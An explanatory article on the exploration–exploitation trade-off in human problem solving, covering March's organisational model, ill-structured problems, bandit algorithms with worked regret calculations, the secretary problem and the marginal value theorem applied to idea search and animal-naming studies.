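# Exploration and exploitation in how people solve open-ended problems

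## What exploration and exploitation mean

Exploration and exploitation are two ways of spending effort on a problem. Exploration means looking for or trying possibilities whose value is not yet known, and exploitation means using, refining or extending a possibility already found. For example, a colleague suggests online booking to the manager of a clinic where patients wait too long for an appointment, and the idea looks promising. The manager can exploit the idea by spending the afternoon working out which appointments to release, how to remind people who forget, and what to do about patients without a smartphone. Or the manager can explore, leaving online booking half worked out to look for a different approach, such as handing routine checks to nurses or phoning patients first to find out who needs a visit. The manager may find nothing better by exploring.

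Exploration and exploitation compete mainly because time is limited, as are money and attention. *The Exploration-Exploitation Dilemma* (Berger-Tal, Nathan and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a scientist, whose research benefits from reading other people's studies but loses the hours spent reading them. The paper describes gathering information and using it as mutually exclusive in many cases, but one action can do some of both. A month's trial of online booking, for example, serves patients and also shows how many of them will use it. A manager who only explores ends the year with new ideas and the same queue, while one who only exploits may end up with an excellent booking system when the real problem was a shortage of nurses.

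### Three origins

Statisticians met the problem in the design of experiments. Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, observed that statistical theory had until recently covered only experiments whose size and make-up the experimenter fixed beforehand. In a sequential design, the results so far help to decide what to sample next. A memoir of Robbins from the National Academy of Sciences (2024) treats that paper as a founding work on bandit problems, in which a person chooses repeatedly among options with unknown average rewards and sees only the reward of the option chosen. Gopnik (2020), in *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, gives an everyday example. Going back to a reliable restaurant brings a good meal but no new information, while trying a new place risks a worse meal but might lead to a better one than any so far.

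The same dilemma is central to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards instead of correct answers. Andrew Barto, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for developing the field, explains why in *Rediscovering Reinforcement Learning* (Communications of the ACM). A filmmaker can learn from a review score roughly how good a film was, but not what it should have been, so the only way to raise the score is to try different films. Barto adds that exploration need not be random. A search is exploratory if nobody can fully anticipate its findings, and an explorer may well carry a detailed map with some blank regions.

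Ecologists came to the subject by asking how long an animal should keep feeding in one place. They use the word patch for a place whose yield falls as the animal uses it, such as a berry bush. Under the best-known rule, the animal should leave when the yield drops to the average for the surroundings. By analogy, a single idea or line of thought is also a patch. The analogy adds a different reason for moving on. A restaurant-goer tries somewhere new because they don't know what it offers, whereas the animal in the standard theory knows its surroundings perfectly and leaves because the berries are running out.

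### March on why exploitation tends to win

Much of the later writing on people and firms takes its wording from *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), by the organisation theorist James March. The paper first defines the terms by listing examples. Exploration includes search, risk taking, experimentation and play, among other things, while exploitation includes refinement, production, efficiency and execution. These lists are a poor guide for classifying a particular remark or hour. Near the end, March more exactly defines the essence of exploitation as the refinement and extension of existing competences, technologies and paradigms, and the essence of exploration as experimentation with new alternatives.

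According to March, exploration and exploitation are both essential and draw on the same scarce resources. Some choices between them are explicit, as when a board divides a budget, while others are implicit in targets, incentives and habits. A health authority that judges its managers on each month's waiting figures has made such an implicit choice, whether or not anyone discussed it.

March's central argument is that adaptive systems drift towards exploitation without anyone deciding to. Work on online booking produces results at this clinic within weeks, in figures the manager can read, while a search for something better may produce results in two years, or at some other clinic, or never. Because feedback from exploitation is quicker and clearer, people get better at exploiting faster than they get better at exploring. Their skill then improves the results of the familiar activity, which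 encourages them to do more of it. An organisation can become so practised at a mediocre method that a superior one looks worse when beginners use it. March concludes that the process works well in the short run but is potentially self-destructive in the long run.

Competition can favour exploration. March calculates what happens when rivals compete to finish first, and finds that the spread of an organisation's results matters more as the number of rivals grows. A better average always helps against one rival, but against a hundred, an organisation with a somewhat lower average and more variable results can have the better chance of winning, since only an exceptional result will do. Similarly, someone who will keep one idea out of twenty needs the best idea to be good, and the other nineteen can be poor.

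March studied the drift towards exploitation with a computer simulation. It has 30 yes-or-no facts, 50 people who each have a belief or no opinion about every fact, and an organisational code, or official view, which starts blank. In each round, people who disagree with the code switch to its view with a fixed probability, and the code shifts towards the majority view among the people who are more accurate than it is. Nobody checks a fact directly. Eventually everyone agrees, rightly or wrongly, and learning stops. Over 80 runs, the final consensus was most accurate when people adopted the code slowly and the code changed quickly to match the better-informed people, because slow learners kept their dissenting views long enough for the accurate ones to spread. A mixture of fast and slow learners did better than a uniform group with the same average speed. March then gave each fact a 2% chance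 of flipping per round. With a fixed staff, the code's accuracy rose, then fell back to around chance and stayed there. When each person had a 10% chance per round of being replaced by a newcomer, accuracy held at a moderate level, even though the newcomers knew less on average than the people who left.

The simulation demonstrates that the mechanism can work, but it uses no data from real organisations. It represents exploration as differences in belief and doesn't model time spent looking for something new, so it can't be used to work out what fraction of their time people should spend looking. It does show why there may be more than one "right amount" of exploration. In the unchanging world, slow learning produced a more accurate consensus but took longer, so the best speed depends on how long the organisation can wait. Before the consensus formed, slow learners contributed most of the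 improvement and fast learners got most of the benefit, which gives people little reason to volunteer as slow learners. March declined to name an optimum and called working one out "a nontrivial exercise".

### Problems with no agreed answer

In March's simulation there is at least a fact of the matter about who is right. Many of the problems people care about offer nothing so firm. An open-ended problem is one with no agreed test for a correct answer and no complete list of options at the start. The idea goes back to work on problem solving in psychology and computer science, and especially to Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*. Herbert Simon began from the opposite case and set out the marks of a well-structured problem:

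1. There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a mechanical way to apply it.
2. There is a problem space, a representation of every state the solver might reach or consider, including the start and the goal.
3. The representation covers the moves from state to state, both the permitted ones and any others the solver might consider.
4. It has room for any knowledge the solver can acquire about the problem.
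5. If the solver acts on the outside world, the representation captures the effects with complete accuracy.
6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computing and searching.

A problem is ill structured to the extent that it lacks these marks. Simon's main example is an architect designing a house without a standard plan to copy. At the outset there is no definite test of a good design, and nobody could list all the options, since the architect might come to consider a geodesic dome or walls of ice. The finished building will also differ from the drawings. Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs, for example, often leaked. The clinic's problem is ill structured for the same reasons. One person wants a shorter average wait, another wants nobody to wait more than a month, and a third wants changes that will not make the receptionists resign. Nobody could list all the possible changes in advance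 either, since someone might think of a new one, such as phoning patients first.

Simon did not believe in a sharp boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems. Even chess is "well structured in the small, but ill structured in the large", because choosing one move is a fairly definite task, while the problem facing the player keeps changing over the whole game. The architect likewise works on one manageable piece at a time, such as the heating system, until something remembered or noticed changes the problem. Simon concluded that ill-structured problems need no wholly new kind of thinking. Reed (2016) reviewed more than 40 years of later work in *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited* and largely agreed, but added that the same principles apply differently as structure weakens. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of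 Planning*, were more pessimistic about public policy. They called its problems "wicked" and argued that no one can describe them definitively, partly because a plural society has no undisputed public good to aim at.

Simon's point about small and large makes exploration hard to count. If the clinic manager compares three suppliers of booking software, that is exploration among suppliers. It is also exploitation of online booking, because the manager has settled on that way of dealing with the queue and is carrying it further. Both descriptions are correct, so an observer has to choose the scale before counting.

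### One structure for many kinds of search

*Exploration versus exploitation in space, mind, and society* (Hills, Todd and colleagues, 2015) makes the strongest case for using the same two terms across all these settings. It argues that search in physical space, in memory and in social groups has a common formal structure and often similar solutions. A radiologist decides whether to keep studying one spot on an X-ray or move to the next. Someone naming animals from memory can try to think of another African animal or switch to Australian ones. Members of a group can copy what already works or try something of their own. Different fields had given this choice different names, such as focused and diffuse search in studies of attention, or depth-first and breadth-first search in artificial intelligence.

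Hills and colleagues go further and suggest that searching the mind may share mechanisms, and an evolutionary origin, with searching for food. Some of their evidence is that dopamine is involved both in reward-seeking across species and in holding on to goals. Other evidence comes from a behavioural experiment in which participants first searched a screen for hidden targets that were either clustered or widely scattered. They then made words out of sets of letters, moving on to a new set whenever they liked. Those who had searched for clustered targets stayed longer with each set of letters than those who had searched for scattered ones. The tendency to stay seems to carry over from space to words, which is good evidence for some shared control. It is weaker evidence about open-ended problems, because whether a string of letters is a word has a definite answer.

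Exploitation can also mean different things in different tasks. In a bandit problem, it can mean choosing the same option again. In the memory example, naming another African animal counts as exploitation even though the person has not named that animal before. The same behaviour could therefore count as exploration under a measure based on novelty and as exploitation under a measure based on staying with a theme.

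Hills and colleagues associate too much exploitation with compulsiveness and groupthink, and too much exploration with impulsiveness and inattention. The best balance plausibly lies somewhere in between, but these associations don't show where, and the researchers' examples suggest that it depends on the problem. In experiments and simulations, groups in which everyone could see everyone else's results did better on problems where steady improvement leads to the best answer. Groups with fewer connections explored for longer and found better long-term solutions on problems with many good answers that fall short of the best.

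Berger-Tal and colleagues also found that the best balance between exploration and exploitation changes over time. They modelled a lifetime in which an animal, a person or a firm divides its effort between gaining knowledge and gaining energy, and computed the division that leaves the most energy at the end. The best plan began with only exploration, moved through a long period of accumulating knowledge, then explored just enough to replace lost knowledge, and finally relied only on existing knowledge. Computing such a plan requires a quantity to maximise, and an open-ended problem may not have one.

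The exploration share is an attractive summary of how someone works because it is a single percentage. An observer might count choices, prompts, minutes or stretches of talk, and the share is the percentage they class as exploration. Researchers have begun to score conversations with chatbots this way. *From Consumption to Collaboration* (Holstein, Diener and Spitzer, 2025), for example, defines the share over segments, meaning unbroken stretches in one mode, but counts prompts in its worked example.

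The measured share of exploration can vary greatly with the unit used. Suppose the clinic manager asks a chatbot six questions in half an hour, all seeking new approaches, then works on online booking for four and a half hours and asks only two more questions. The exploration share is 75% by prompts, 50% by segments (one stretch out of two), and 10% by time. Asking whether there is a healthy exploration share therefore requires specifying the unit first.

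## What bandit mathematics says about how much to explore

Mathematicians can calculate how much exploration is best in a few simplified situations. The most studied is the bandit problem, named after "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine. A gambler at a row of slot machines can find out which pays best only by playing them. A clinic with two wordings for its appointment reminders has the same problem. It sends each patient one wording and sees whether that patient turns up, but never finds out whether the other wording would have worked.

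The original motivation for the bandit problem was clinical trials, where a doctor has to choose a treatment for the next patient. William Thompson took up the problem with these trials in mind in 1933 (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012, *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*). In the standard version, the list of options is complete from the start, each option's average reward stays fixed, and every choice immediately produces a numerical reward.

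### Regret

Mathematicians score a method of choosing by its regret, the reward lost compared with having chosen the best option every time. If μ* is the average reward of the best option, and μ(aₜ) is the average reward of the option chosen at step t, the regret after n choices is

R(n) = nμ* − E[μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(aₙ)]

where E stands for the expected value, since luck affects which options a person ends up choosing. Another way to get the same number is to take each option's gap, meaning how far its average falls short of the best one, multiply it by the expected number of times the person chooses that option, and add up the results. If wording A brings in 80% of patients and wording B 60%, the gap is 0.2, and sending wording B to 50 patients costs the clinic ten attended appointments on average.

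Regret is useful for comparing methods in mathematical analysis or simulations, but the clinic can't calculate its own regret because it doesn't know the true averages.

### Four ways of choosing

Suppose wording A has brought in 400 of 500 patients so far, and wording B 12 of 20. Wording B looks worse, but 20 patients are not many.

Epsilon-greedy choice is the simplest method. The clinic fixes a small number ε, say 0.1. For each patient, it uses the wording with the better record with probability 0.9 and otherwise picks one of the two at random. If A has the better record, B still goes to 5% of patients. With a fixed ε, that share stays at 5% even after results from ten thousand patients have confirmed that A is better, so the regret grows by ε/2 times the gap with every choice. The usual remedy is to shrink ε over time.

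Under explore-then-commit, the clinic tries each wording a set number of times, m, compares the averages, and uses the better wording for everyone after that. The first 2m choices are exploration, which makes it easy to count, but choosing m is hard.

The upper confidence bound method, or UCB, gives each option the benefit of the doubt. It adds a bonus to the option's average, and the bonus is larger for options with fewer trials. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi call the underlying principle optimism in the face of uncertainty. For rewards between 0 and 1, one version of the score is

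score = average so far + √(α ln t / 2T)

where t is the number of the current choice, T is how many times the person has tried that option, and α is a constant above 2. With α = 3, wording A has a bonus of 0.14 and a score of 0.94. Wording B has a bonus of 0.68 and a score of 1.28, so the next patient gets wording B. If B's record later reached 60 out of 100, its score would be down to 0.91 and the clinic would return to A. Since ln t keeps rising slowly, B still gets another trial now and then, at longer and longer intervals.

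Thompson sampling uses chance differently from epsilon-greedy choice. For each wording, the clinic keeps a probability distribution over its true success rate, given the results so far. Before each reminder, it draws one success rate at random from each distribution and sends the wording with the higher draw. It then updates that wording's distribution with the result. The probability that the clinic sends a wording therefore equals the probability, on current evidence, that the wording is the better one. If the clinic began by treating all success rates as equally likely, it would now send wording B less than 2% of the time. UCB and Thompson sampling both have good long-run guarantees, yet they recommend very different things for the next patient.

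UCB is an example of directed exploration, which means choosing an option because little is known about it. Epsilon-greedy choice is an example of random exploration, which means departing from the best-looking option by chance. It is as likely to try a wording that has failed a thousand times as one that has failed twice. Thompson sampling combines the two. Its choices are random, but a poor-looking option is more likely to be chosen when there is little evidence about it. Psychologists use the same distinction to describe how people behave in bandit experiments.

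Only explore-then-commit divides neatly into exploration and exploitation. According to Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, the key to a good strategy is, in a certain sense, to do both at once. UCB, for example, selects each reminder using a score that combines past success with uncertainty. An observer could count the reminders that did not use the best-looking wording as exploration, but UCB itself doesn't specify how to make that count.

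### The Gittins index

In the 1970s, John Gittins found an optimal rule for one version of the problem. It assigns each option a number, now called the Gittins index, and always chooses the option with the highest index. The index is the fixed payment per round that a person would find as attractive as the uncertain option, given that they may drop that option at any time. An option with few trials can have an index well above its average payoff so far, because a person can keep it if it turns out well and drop it otherwise.

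In *The Gittins Index*, Scully and Terenin (2025) summarise the idea as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one. Its practical advantage is that each option's index doesn't depend on the other options, so a problem with 50 options becomes 50 much smaller problems.

The proof for the classic bandit version relies on several assumptions:

- A reward counts for less the later it comes, by the same factor each round, and the rounds never end.
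- The person starts with a probability distribution for the quality of each option.
- Learning about one option reveals nothing about another.
- An option stays as it was while the person is choosing something else.

In *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, Lattimore (2015) studied the index rule with a fixed number of rounds and no discounting. The rule is then no longer optimal in general, but its regret stays close to the best achievable. As the last round approaches, information is worth less because there are fewer choices left in which to use it, so each option's index falls towards its observed average and a person following the rule stops exploring.

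### A worked example

With explore-then-commit, we can work out the best amount of exploration by hand. In an example with two options, the average rewards differ by D, and each option's rewards are normally distributed around its average with standard deviation 1. A person has n choices in total and tries each option m times before committing to one.

The trials cost something, because m of them go to the worse option and each loses D on average. After the trials there is also a risk that the worse option has the higher average by luck. The probability of this is at most e^(−mD²/4), and the mistake would cost D on every remaining choice. Together,

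regret ≤ mD + nD e^(−mD²/4)

More testing raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is smallest where one further trial adds as much to the first term as it takes off the second, which happens when e^(mD²/4) = nD²/4. Solving for m gives

m = (4/D²) ln(nD²/4)

rounded up to a whole number, and never less than 1. With D = 1 and n = 100, this is 4 ln 25, or about 12.9, so the person should try each option 13 times. That makes 26 exploratory choices out of 100, an exploration share of 26%.

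This formula calls for more testing than needed because its bound overstates the risk of picking the wrong option. After 13 trials of each option, the bound is 3.9%, but the true risk is about 0.5%. Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016), in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, derived a sharper formula that calls for less testing. At 100 choices, it gives 7 trials of each option, with an expected regret of about 9.6 instead of 13.4.

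| Total choices | Trials of each option | Exploration share | Trials of each, sharper formula | Exploration share, sharper formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 | 26% | 7 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 23 | 4.6% | 15 | 3.0% |
| 10,000 | 32 | 0.64% | 23 | 0.46% |

The two formulas differ by almost a factor of two at 100 choices, but in both, the share of choices spent exploring falls steeply as the number of choices grows. After 10,000 choices, a person using epsilon-greedy choice with a fixed ε of 0.1 would have a regret of about 500, while a person who tried each option 32 times and then committed to one would have a regret of about 32.

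The best amount of exploration also depends heavily on the size of the gap, because smaller differences take longer to detect. With 1,000 choices, if D is 0.25 instead of 1, the simple formula gives 176 trials of each option, and the share of choices spent exploring rises from 4.6% to 35%. (The sharper formula gives 17%.) For a gap of 0.05, the simple formula gives only one trial of each option, because 1,000 choices are too few to find out which is better.

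Choosing m requires knowing D, which is part of what the person is trying to find out. Garivier and colleagues conclude that no fixed number of trials works when the gap is unknown, and that the person must use the results to decide when to stop testing. In one of their methods, the person alternates between the options until the difference between the two averages is large enough. With 1,000 choices, a difference of 1.25 is enough after 10 trials of each option, and 0.80 is enough after 20.

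Committing to one option after a test increases regret, even when the stopping point is well chosen. Garivier and colleagues proved that when the horizon n is long and the gap D between the options is unknown, the best explore-then-commit method has a regret of about 4 ln(n)/D, twice that of methods that keep mixing exploration with exploitation. A person who has committed can't switch if the option that won the test starts to disappoint. Companies face this extra regret when they test two versions of a website for a week and then show everyone the winner for the rest of the month.

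The penalty depends on what counts as exploring. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) restates the 4 ln(n)/D limit for a test phase that strictly alternates between the two options. According to the paper, if the test phase could follow any rule, a person could use a method like UCB and never end the phase, and the penalty would disappear.

### Why the share shrinks

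In the table, each tenfold increase in the number of choices adds only nine or ten trials of each option under the simple formula. The loss from a mistake grows in proportion to the number of remaining choices, so with ten times as many remaining, the chance of a mistake has to be ten times smaller. That chance falls exponentially with testing, so a fixed number of extra trials is enough.

The pattern holds well beyond this example. In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved that if a method does well on every bandit problem of this kind, its regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the horizon. As Lattimore explains, UCB attains this rate, so in that sense it is optimal. Its regret from each inferior option is of the order of ln(n)/D, so it chooses that option about ln(n)/D² times, up to a constant factor. As n grows, the share of choices that go to that option shrinks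 towards zero. Bui and Johari, in *Committing Bandits*, found the same rate in a model where people must eventually commit and each step carries a larger penalty during experimentation than afterwards. If people can choose when to commit, the best time is after a number of steps proportional to ln n.

Simpler methods explore more. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) analyses a version of epsilon-greedy choice in which ε shrinks in proportion to t^(−1/3) and doesn't depend on the gap. The number of exploratory choices up to step t is then of order t^(2/3). Ignoring constants, that is 10% of the first 1,000 choices and 1% of the first million. The share of exploratory choices still goes to zero, but much more slowly.

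As the horizon lengthens, the share of choices spent exploring shrinks, but the number of exploratory choices rises, from 26 to 46 to 64 in the worked example. The share is an average over the whole run. Someone following explore-then-commit explores 100% of the time at first and 0% later, so the share measured over a short stretch depends mostly on when in the run that stretch falls.

### When rewards drift

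All of these results assume that the averages stay fixed. Suppose the clinic starts serving a new housing estate with many young families, and wording B becomes the better one. If the clinic stopped sending wording B years ago, it has no way to notice the change.

*On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008) shows how much a method can lose by exploring too little when rewards change. If a method has logarithmic regret under fixed rewards, as standard UCB does, its regret over n choices is at least of order n/ln n when rewards change abruptly. Ignoring constant factors, 10,000 choices would give a regret of about 9 under fixed rewards and at least 1,086 under abrupt changes. UCB rarely retries options that have done badly, which makes it efficient when rewards are stable but slow to detect that a rejected option has improved.

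The paper analyses two remedies: discounted UCB, which gives older rewards less weight, and sliding-window UCB, which uses only the most recent rewards. If the clinic hasn't sent wording B for a long time, few of B's results remain in the window, so its uncertainty bonus rises and the clinic tries it again. Discounting or dropping older rewards wastes information when nothing has changed, so the best window length depends on how often conditions change.

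*Discounted Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2023) surveys earlier work and reports that several such methods have a regret of at most about √(nB), where n is the number of choices and B is the number of changes. With four changes in total, this limit falls from 6.3% of the number of choices to 0.63% as the number of choices rises from 1,000 to 100,000. With a change every 100 choices, it stays at 10% however long the process runs. If the world keeps changing at a steady rate, exploration therefore has to continue at a level that depends on that rate.

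Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi also describe a more extreme case, a rigged casino whose owner sets the payouts and may study how the gambler plays. If the gambler follows a fixed rule, the owner can work out the next choice and make it pay badly. The gambler therefore needs some randomness to be unpredictable.

### When only the final pick counts

Regret adds up the losses from every choice. It is the right measure for reminders, since each one goes to a real patient, but the wrong one for someone who tests options in private and then puts one into practice. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, compare a medical trial with a test of face creams. In the trial, a poor treatment harms the patient who receives it. The cosmetics company tests several formulas before launch and cares only about the quality of the one it finally sells.

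In best-option identification, success is measured by simple regret, the gap between the best option and the one finally recommended. According to *Multi-Armed Sampling Problem and the End of Exploration* (2025), a person who minimises simple regret can ignore the usual trade-off between exploration and exploitation, because poor choices before the last one do not count against them. The only limit is the number of trials available.

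When only the final pick matters, the best plan involves much more exploration. Bubeck and colleagues found that the final pick improves fastest in the long run if the number of trials of every option grows in proportion to the total. Minimising ordinary regret requires trials of inferior options to grow only logarithmically. In the worked example with 100 choices, 13 trials of each option took up 26% of the choices and left a 0.5% risk of preferring the wrong one. With the same options and noise, a person who cares only about the final pick can use all 100 choices to explore, 50 on each option, which reduces the risk to about one in 3.5 million.

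The two aims conflict. Bubeck and colleagues proved that with three or more options, the smaller the regret a method guarantees during testing, the larger the simple regret it may leave at the end. A method that spends nearly all its trials on the apparent favourite collects little evidence about the rivals. But their simulations and further analysis also showed that with a small or moderate number of trials, methods designed for ordinary regret can make better final picks than testing every option equally, because they use past results to avoid wasting trials on hopeless options.

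Looking usually costs something, even when bad candidates do no harm. Scully and Terenin explain this case with a problem called Pandora's box, where a person pays to open boxes but keeps the contents of only one. Suppose the clinic manager already has a booking plan worth 10. The manager can pay 1 to investigate handing routine checks to nurses, which has an even chance of being worth 14 and is otherwise worth nothing. The manager can also pay another 1 to investigate a merger with a neighbouring clinic, which has a one-in-five chance of being worth 18 and is otherwise worth nothing.

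If the manager has time for both investigations, the merger should come first, and the nurses only if the merger fails. That plan is worth 11.4 on average, compared with 11.3 for the reverse order and 10 for stopping at once. The merger comes first even though its average value is only 3.6, against 7 for the nurses. If the manager had time for only one investigation, it should be the nurses. The Gittins index gives the order for both investigations without comparing whole plans. An option's index is the value already in hand at which investigating that option would just break even, which is 13 for the merger and 12 for the nurses.

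The manager can investigate a long shot first because a bad result loses only the cost of investigating, and the booking plan is still available. The stopping rule uses no percentage. The search ends when the best plan in hand is worth more than the index of every remaining box. If the booking plan had been worth 15, the manager should have investigated nothing.

### The secretary problem and the 37% rule

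In the secretary problem, an employer interviews n candidates one at a time, in random order. After each interview, the employer must immediately hire or reject that candidate, knowing only how the candidates seen so far rank against each other. The best strategy is to reject the first 37% of candidates and then hire the first one who is better than everyone before.

To derive the 37% figure, suppose the employer automatically rejects the first r of n candidates. The best candidate is equally likely to be in any position, so the chance that they are in position i is 1/n. If i is greater than r, the employer reaches them only if the best of the previous i − 1 candidates was among the first r, which has probability r/(i − 1). Multiplying these two probabilities and adding the results for all positions after r gives the probability of success, which for large n is close to −x ln x, where x =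 r/n. This is largest when x = 1/e, or about 37%, and the probability of hiring the best candidate is then also about 37%.

The employer must know how many candidates there are, can never call one back, and can judge each one only by comparison with the others. The aim is also peculiar, since hiring the second-best candidate counts as a complete failure. Changing only the aim changes how many candidates the employer should reject at the start. Suppose the employer still sees only rankings but wants the highest average quality, with quality spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 candidates, the best rule of the same form rejects the first 9 instead of the first 37, and raises the average quality of the person hired from 0.80 to 0.91.

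The 37% is also not the share of the search spent exploring, because the employer keeps interviewing new people after that point and, with many candidates, sees about 74% of them on average before the process ends. In both phases the employer is looking at people whose value is not yet known, but is willing to hire only in the second.

People solving a problem are rarely in the employer's position. The clinic manager can drop online booking in March and return to it in June, and would be content with the second-best solution to the queue. Ideas don't arrive in random order, since later ones often build on earlier ones. The manager can also improve an idea rather than just accept or reject it. Most importantly, the 37% rule requires knowing the total number of options, and nobody knows how many ideas there are for shortening the queue.

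## What foraging theory says about when to leave an idea

In a standard bandit problem, someone who knows which option is best should stay with it, because its average reward doesn't change with use. Work on an idea often yields less over time, like a patch where a forager is using up the food. In the first week of planning online booking, the clinic manager decides which appointments to release and how to remind people who forget, but by the sixth week the manager is choosing the colour of the buttons.

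### The marginal value theorem

In 1976 the ecologist Eric Charnov published the marginal value theorem, the rule that an animal should leave a patch when the rate at which it finds food there drops to the average for the surroundings, including time spent travelling between patches. An animal that leaves every berry bush too early spends too much time walking, and one that leaves too late spends too much time hunting for the last few berries. Following this rule brings in the most food per hour.

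Let g(t) be the amount an animal gets from a patch in t minutes, and let T be the travel time between patches. If all patches are alike, the average rate is

R(t) = g(t) / (t + T)

Another minute in the patch raises this average if the minute brings in more than the average, and lowers it if it brings in less. The best time to leave, t*, is when the two are equal:

g′(t*) = g(t*) / (t* + T)

where g′(t*) is the rate of gain at the moment of leaving.

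Suppose a bush yields g(t) = 10t/(t + 5) berries in t minutes. That is 5 berries after 5 minutes and 6.7 after 10, and the total never quite reaches 10 however long the animal stays. The rate of gain is g′(t) = 50/(t + 5)², so the condition for leaving becomes

50/(t + 5)² = 10t / ((t + 5)(t + T))

This simplifies to t² = 5T, so the best stay is √(5T) minutes. If the bushes are 5 minutes apart, the animal should stay 5 minutes at each and will spend half its time travelling. When it leaves, it is gaining 0.5 berries a minute, the same as its overall average of 5 berries every 10 minutes. If the bushes are 20 minutes apart, it should stay 10 minutes at each and will spend two thirds of its time travelling.

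| Travel time (minutes) | Best stay (minutes) | Share of time travelling | Patches per hour | Berries per patch | Berries per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 31% | 18.5 | 3.1 | 57 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 6 | 5 | 30 |
| 20 | 10 | 67% | 2 | 6.7 | 13 |
| 80 | 20 | 80% | 0.6 | 8 | 4.8 |

Travelling to find the next patch corresponds to exploration, and feeding corresponds to exploitation. Longer searches therefore increase exploration if it is measured by share of time, but reduce it if it is measured by number of switches. Suppose the clinic manager gets new approaches from colleagues, and each approach yields improvements at the same rate as the bush yields berries. If finding a colleague with a fresh approach takes 5 minutes, the manager should switch six times an hour and spend half the time looking. If it takes 20 minutes, the manager should switch twice an hour and spend two thirds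 of the time looking. Exploration would make up 50% of segments in both cases, because looking and developing alternate.

In a bandit problem with fixed rewards, the best share of time to spend exploring shrinks as the horizon lengthens. A forager's share doesn't, because every bush eventually runs out and the forager has to find another.

The example also shows that the exact exploration share may not matter much, at least on this curve. With bushes 5 minutes apart, an animal that stays 2.5 minutes at each has an exploration share of 67%, and one that stays 10 minutes has a share of 33%, but both get 89% of the best possible rate.

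When patches differ, an animal should, according to the theorem, leave each one at the same rate of gain, and so stay for different lengths of time. If the average for the environment is 0.5 berries a minute and the animal finds a rare bush with half the usual yield, it should leave after about 2 minutes instead of 5. It should skip a bush with a fifth of the usual yield, where even the first berries come at only 0.4 a minute. By analogy, someone who spends an hour on every idea spends too much time on poor ideas and too little on good ones. Whether a mediocre idea deserves any time depends on what else the person could be working on.

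The theorem's assumptions suit a bird better than a clinic manager. According to Stephens, in *Foraging Theory Up, Down, and Sideways*, these include that the forager maximises its long-term average intake, comes across patches one after another, and can't search for a new patch while feeding in the current one. A manager, however, can easily think of phoning patients first while working on online booking. Eliassen (2009) also questions how a forager could know the average rate for its habitat. It would have to learn the rate or be born with some expectation of it. A manager who has developed only one idea has very little to compare it with.

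### Foraging for information

Pirolli and Card (1995), in *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments*, applied foraging theory to people looking for information. Their example was Scatter/Gather, a program for browsing large document collections. It sorts a collection into perhaps ten groups and shows some typical words and three typical titles from each. The user can pick a few groups and have the program sort their contents into new groups, or open a group and go through its titles.

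In this theory, a group of documents is a patch. If the relevant titles are scattered at random through the list, the user finds them at a steady rate and has no reason to abandon a worthwhile group halfway down. If the program puts the titles most likely to be relevant at the top, the user finds fewer relevant ones further down. Pirolli and Card showed that the user would then collect relevant documents faster overall and should spend less time in each group, so more frequent switching can be a sign that a tool has improved.

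They also worked out the best sequence of moves for a user with a deadline. Early on, when there is plenty of time and few of the documents in view are relevant, the user should keep regrouping to find a better collection. Later, the user should switch to collecting titles. With a deadline, then, it is best to explore first and exploit afterwards. The basic theorem lacks this pattern because it assumes an endless series of patches.

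Another part of the theory, the information diet, covers which items are worth handling. The user ranks the types of item by expected value per minute of handling, and accepts a lower-ranked type only if it is worth at least as much per minute as the average from sticking to the better ones. Pirolli and Card give the example of junk mail, which a user with better things to read should ignore no matter how much of it arrives. Their later paper, *Information foraging* (1999), added information scent, the cues people use to judge what a source is worth before opening it. Other researchers have since applied information foraging to new settings, including conversations with chatbots.

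Pirolli and Card expected most searches for information to serve some larger, ill-structured problem, such as choosing a graduate school or planning for retirement. A document's value then depends on how much it improves the eventual decision. For their calculations, however, they measured the gain from a search by counting the documents that experts had judged relevant. They took the times for their calculations from four people at their research centre, including themselves. The paper shows how to calculate a good search strategy once somebody has defined the gain, but it doesn't test whether people follow that strategy.

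### Naming animals

*Optimal Foraging in Semantic Memory* (Hills, Jones and Todd, 2012) is the best-known test of the theorem in human thinking. Hills and colleagues asked 141 students at Indiana University to type as many animals as they could in three minutes. The students named 37 animals each on average, and 369 different animals in total. People doing this task tend to produce related animals in bursts, such as several pets and then several sea creatures, with longer pauses between bursts. Hills and colleagues treated each burst as a patch and tested whether people left it when they should, according to the theorem.

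To do this, they needed a rule for deciding when someone had switched patches. They used two:

- **Categories.** An existing scheme sorts animals into 22 overlapping categories, such as African animals and beasts of burden. A switch occurs when an animal shares no category with the one before it.
- **Similarity.** A computer model called BEAGLE estimated how similar any two animals are from the contexts in which their names appear in Wikipedia. A switch occurs where the similarity between neighbouring animals dips. In a sequence A, B, C, D, there is a switch after B if B and C are less similar than both A and B, and C and D.

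About 65% of the switches under the similarity rule were also switches under the category rule. The two rules therefore differ fairly often on when a person was exploring, even in a task this simple.

The researchers used the time between answers to measure the rate of gain, since a longer gap means a lower rate. On average, the first animal in a new patch took longer than the person's overall average, and the second took less. As the theorem predicts, the gaps then lengthened within the patch but stayed below the overall average until the person switched. The animals named just before a switch also had fewer close relatives left to name than those named just after one, which suggests that people were leaving depleted patches.

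For 132 of the 141 students, the gap before the last animal in a patch did not differ significantly from the student's overall average. For the other nine, it was shorter. These results fit the theorem, but they are weak evidence of precise timing, because a test on a few dozen words per person can easily miss a real difference.

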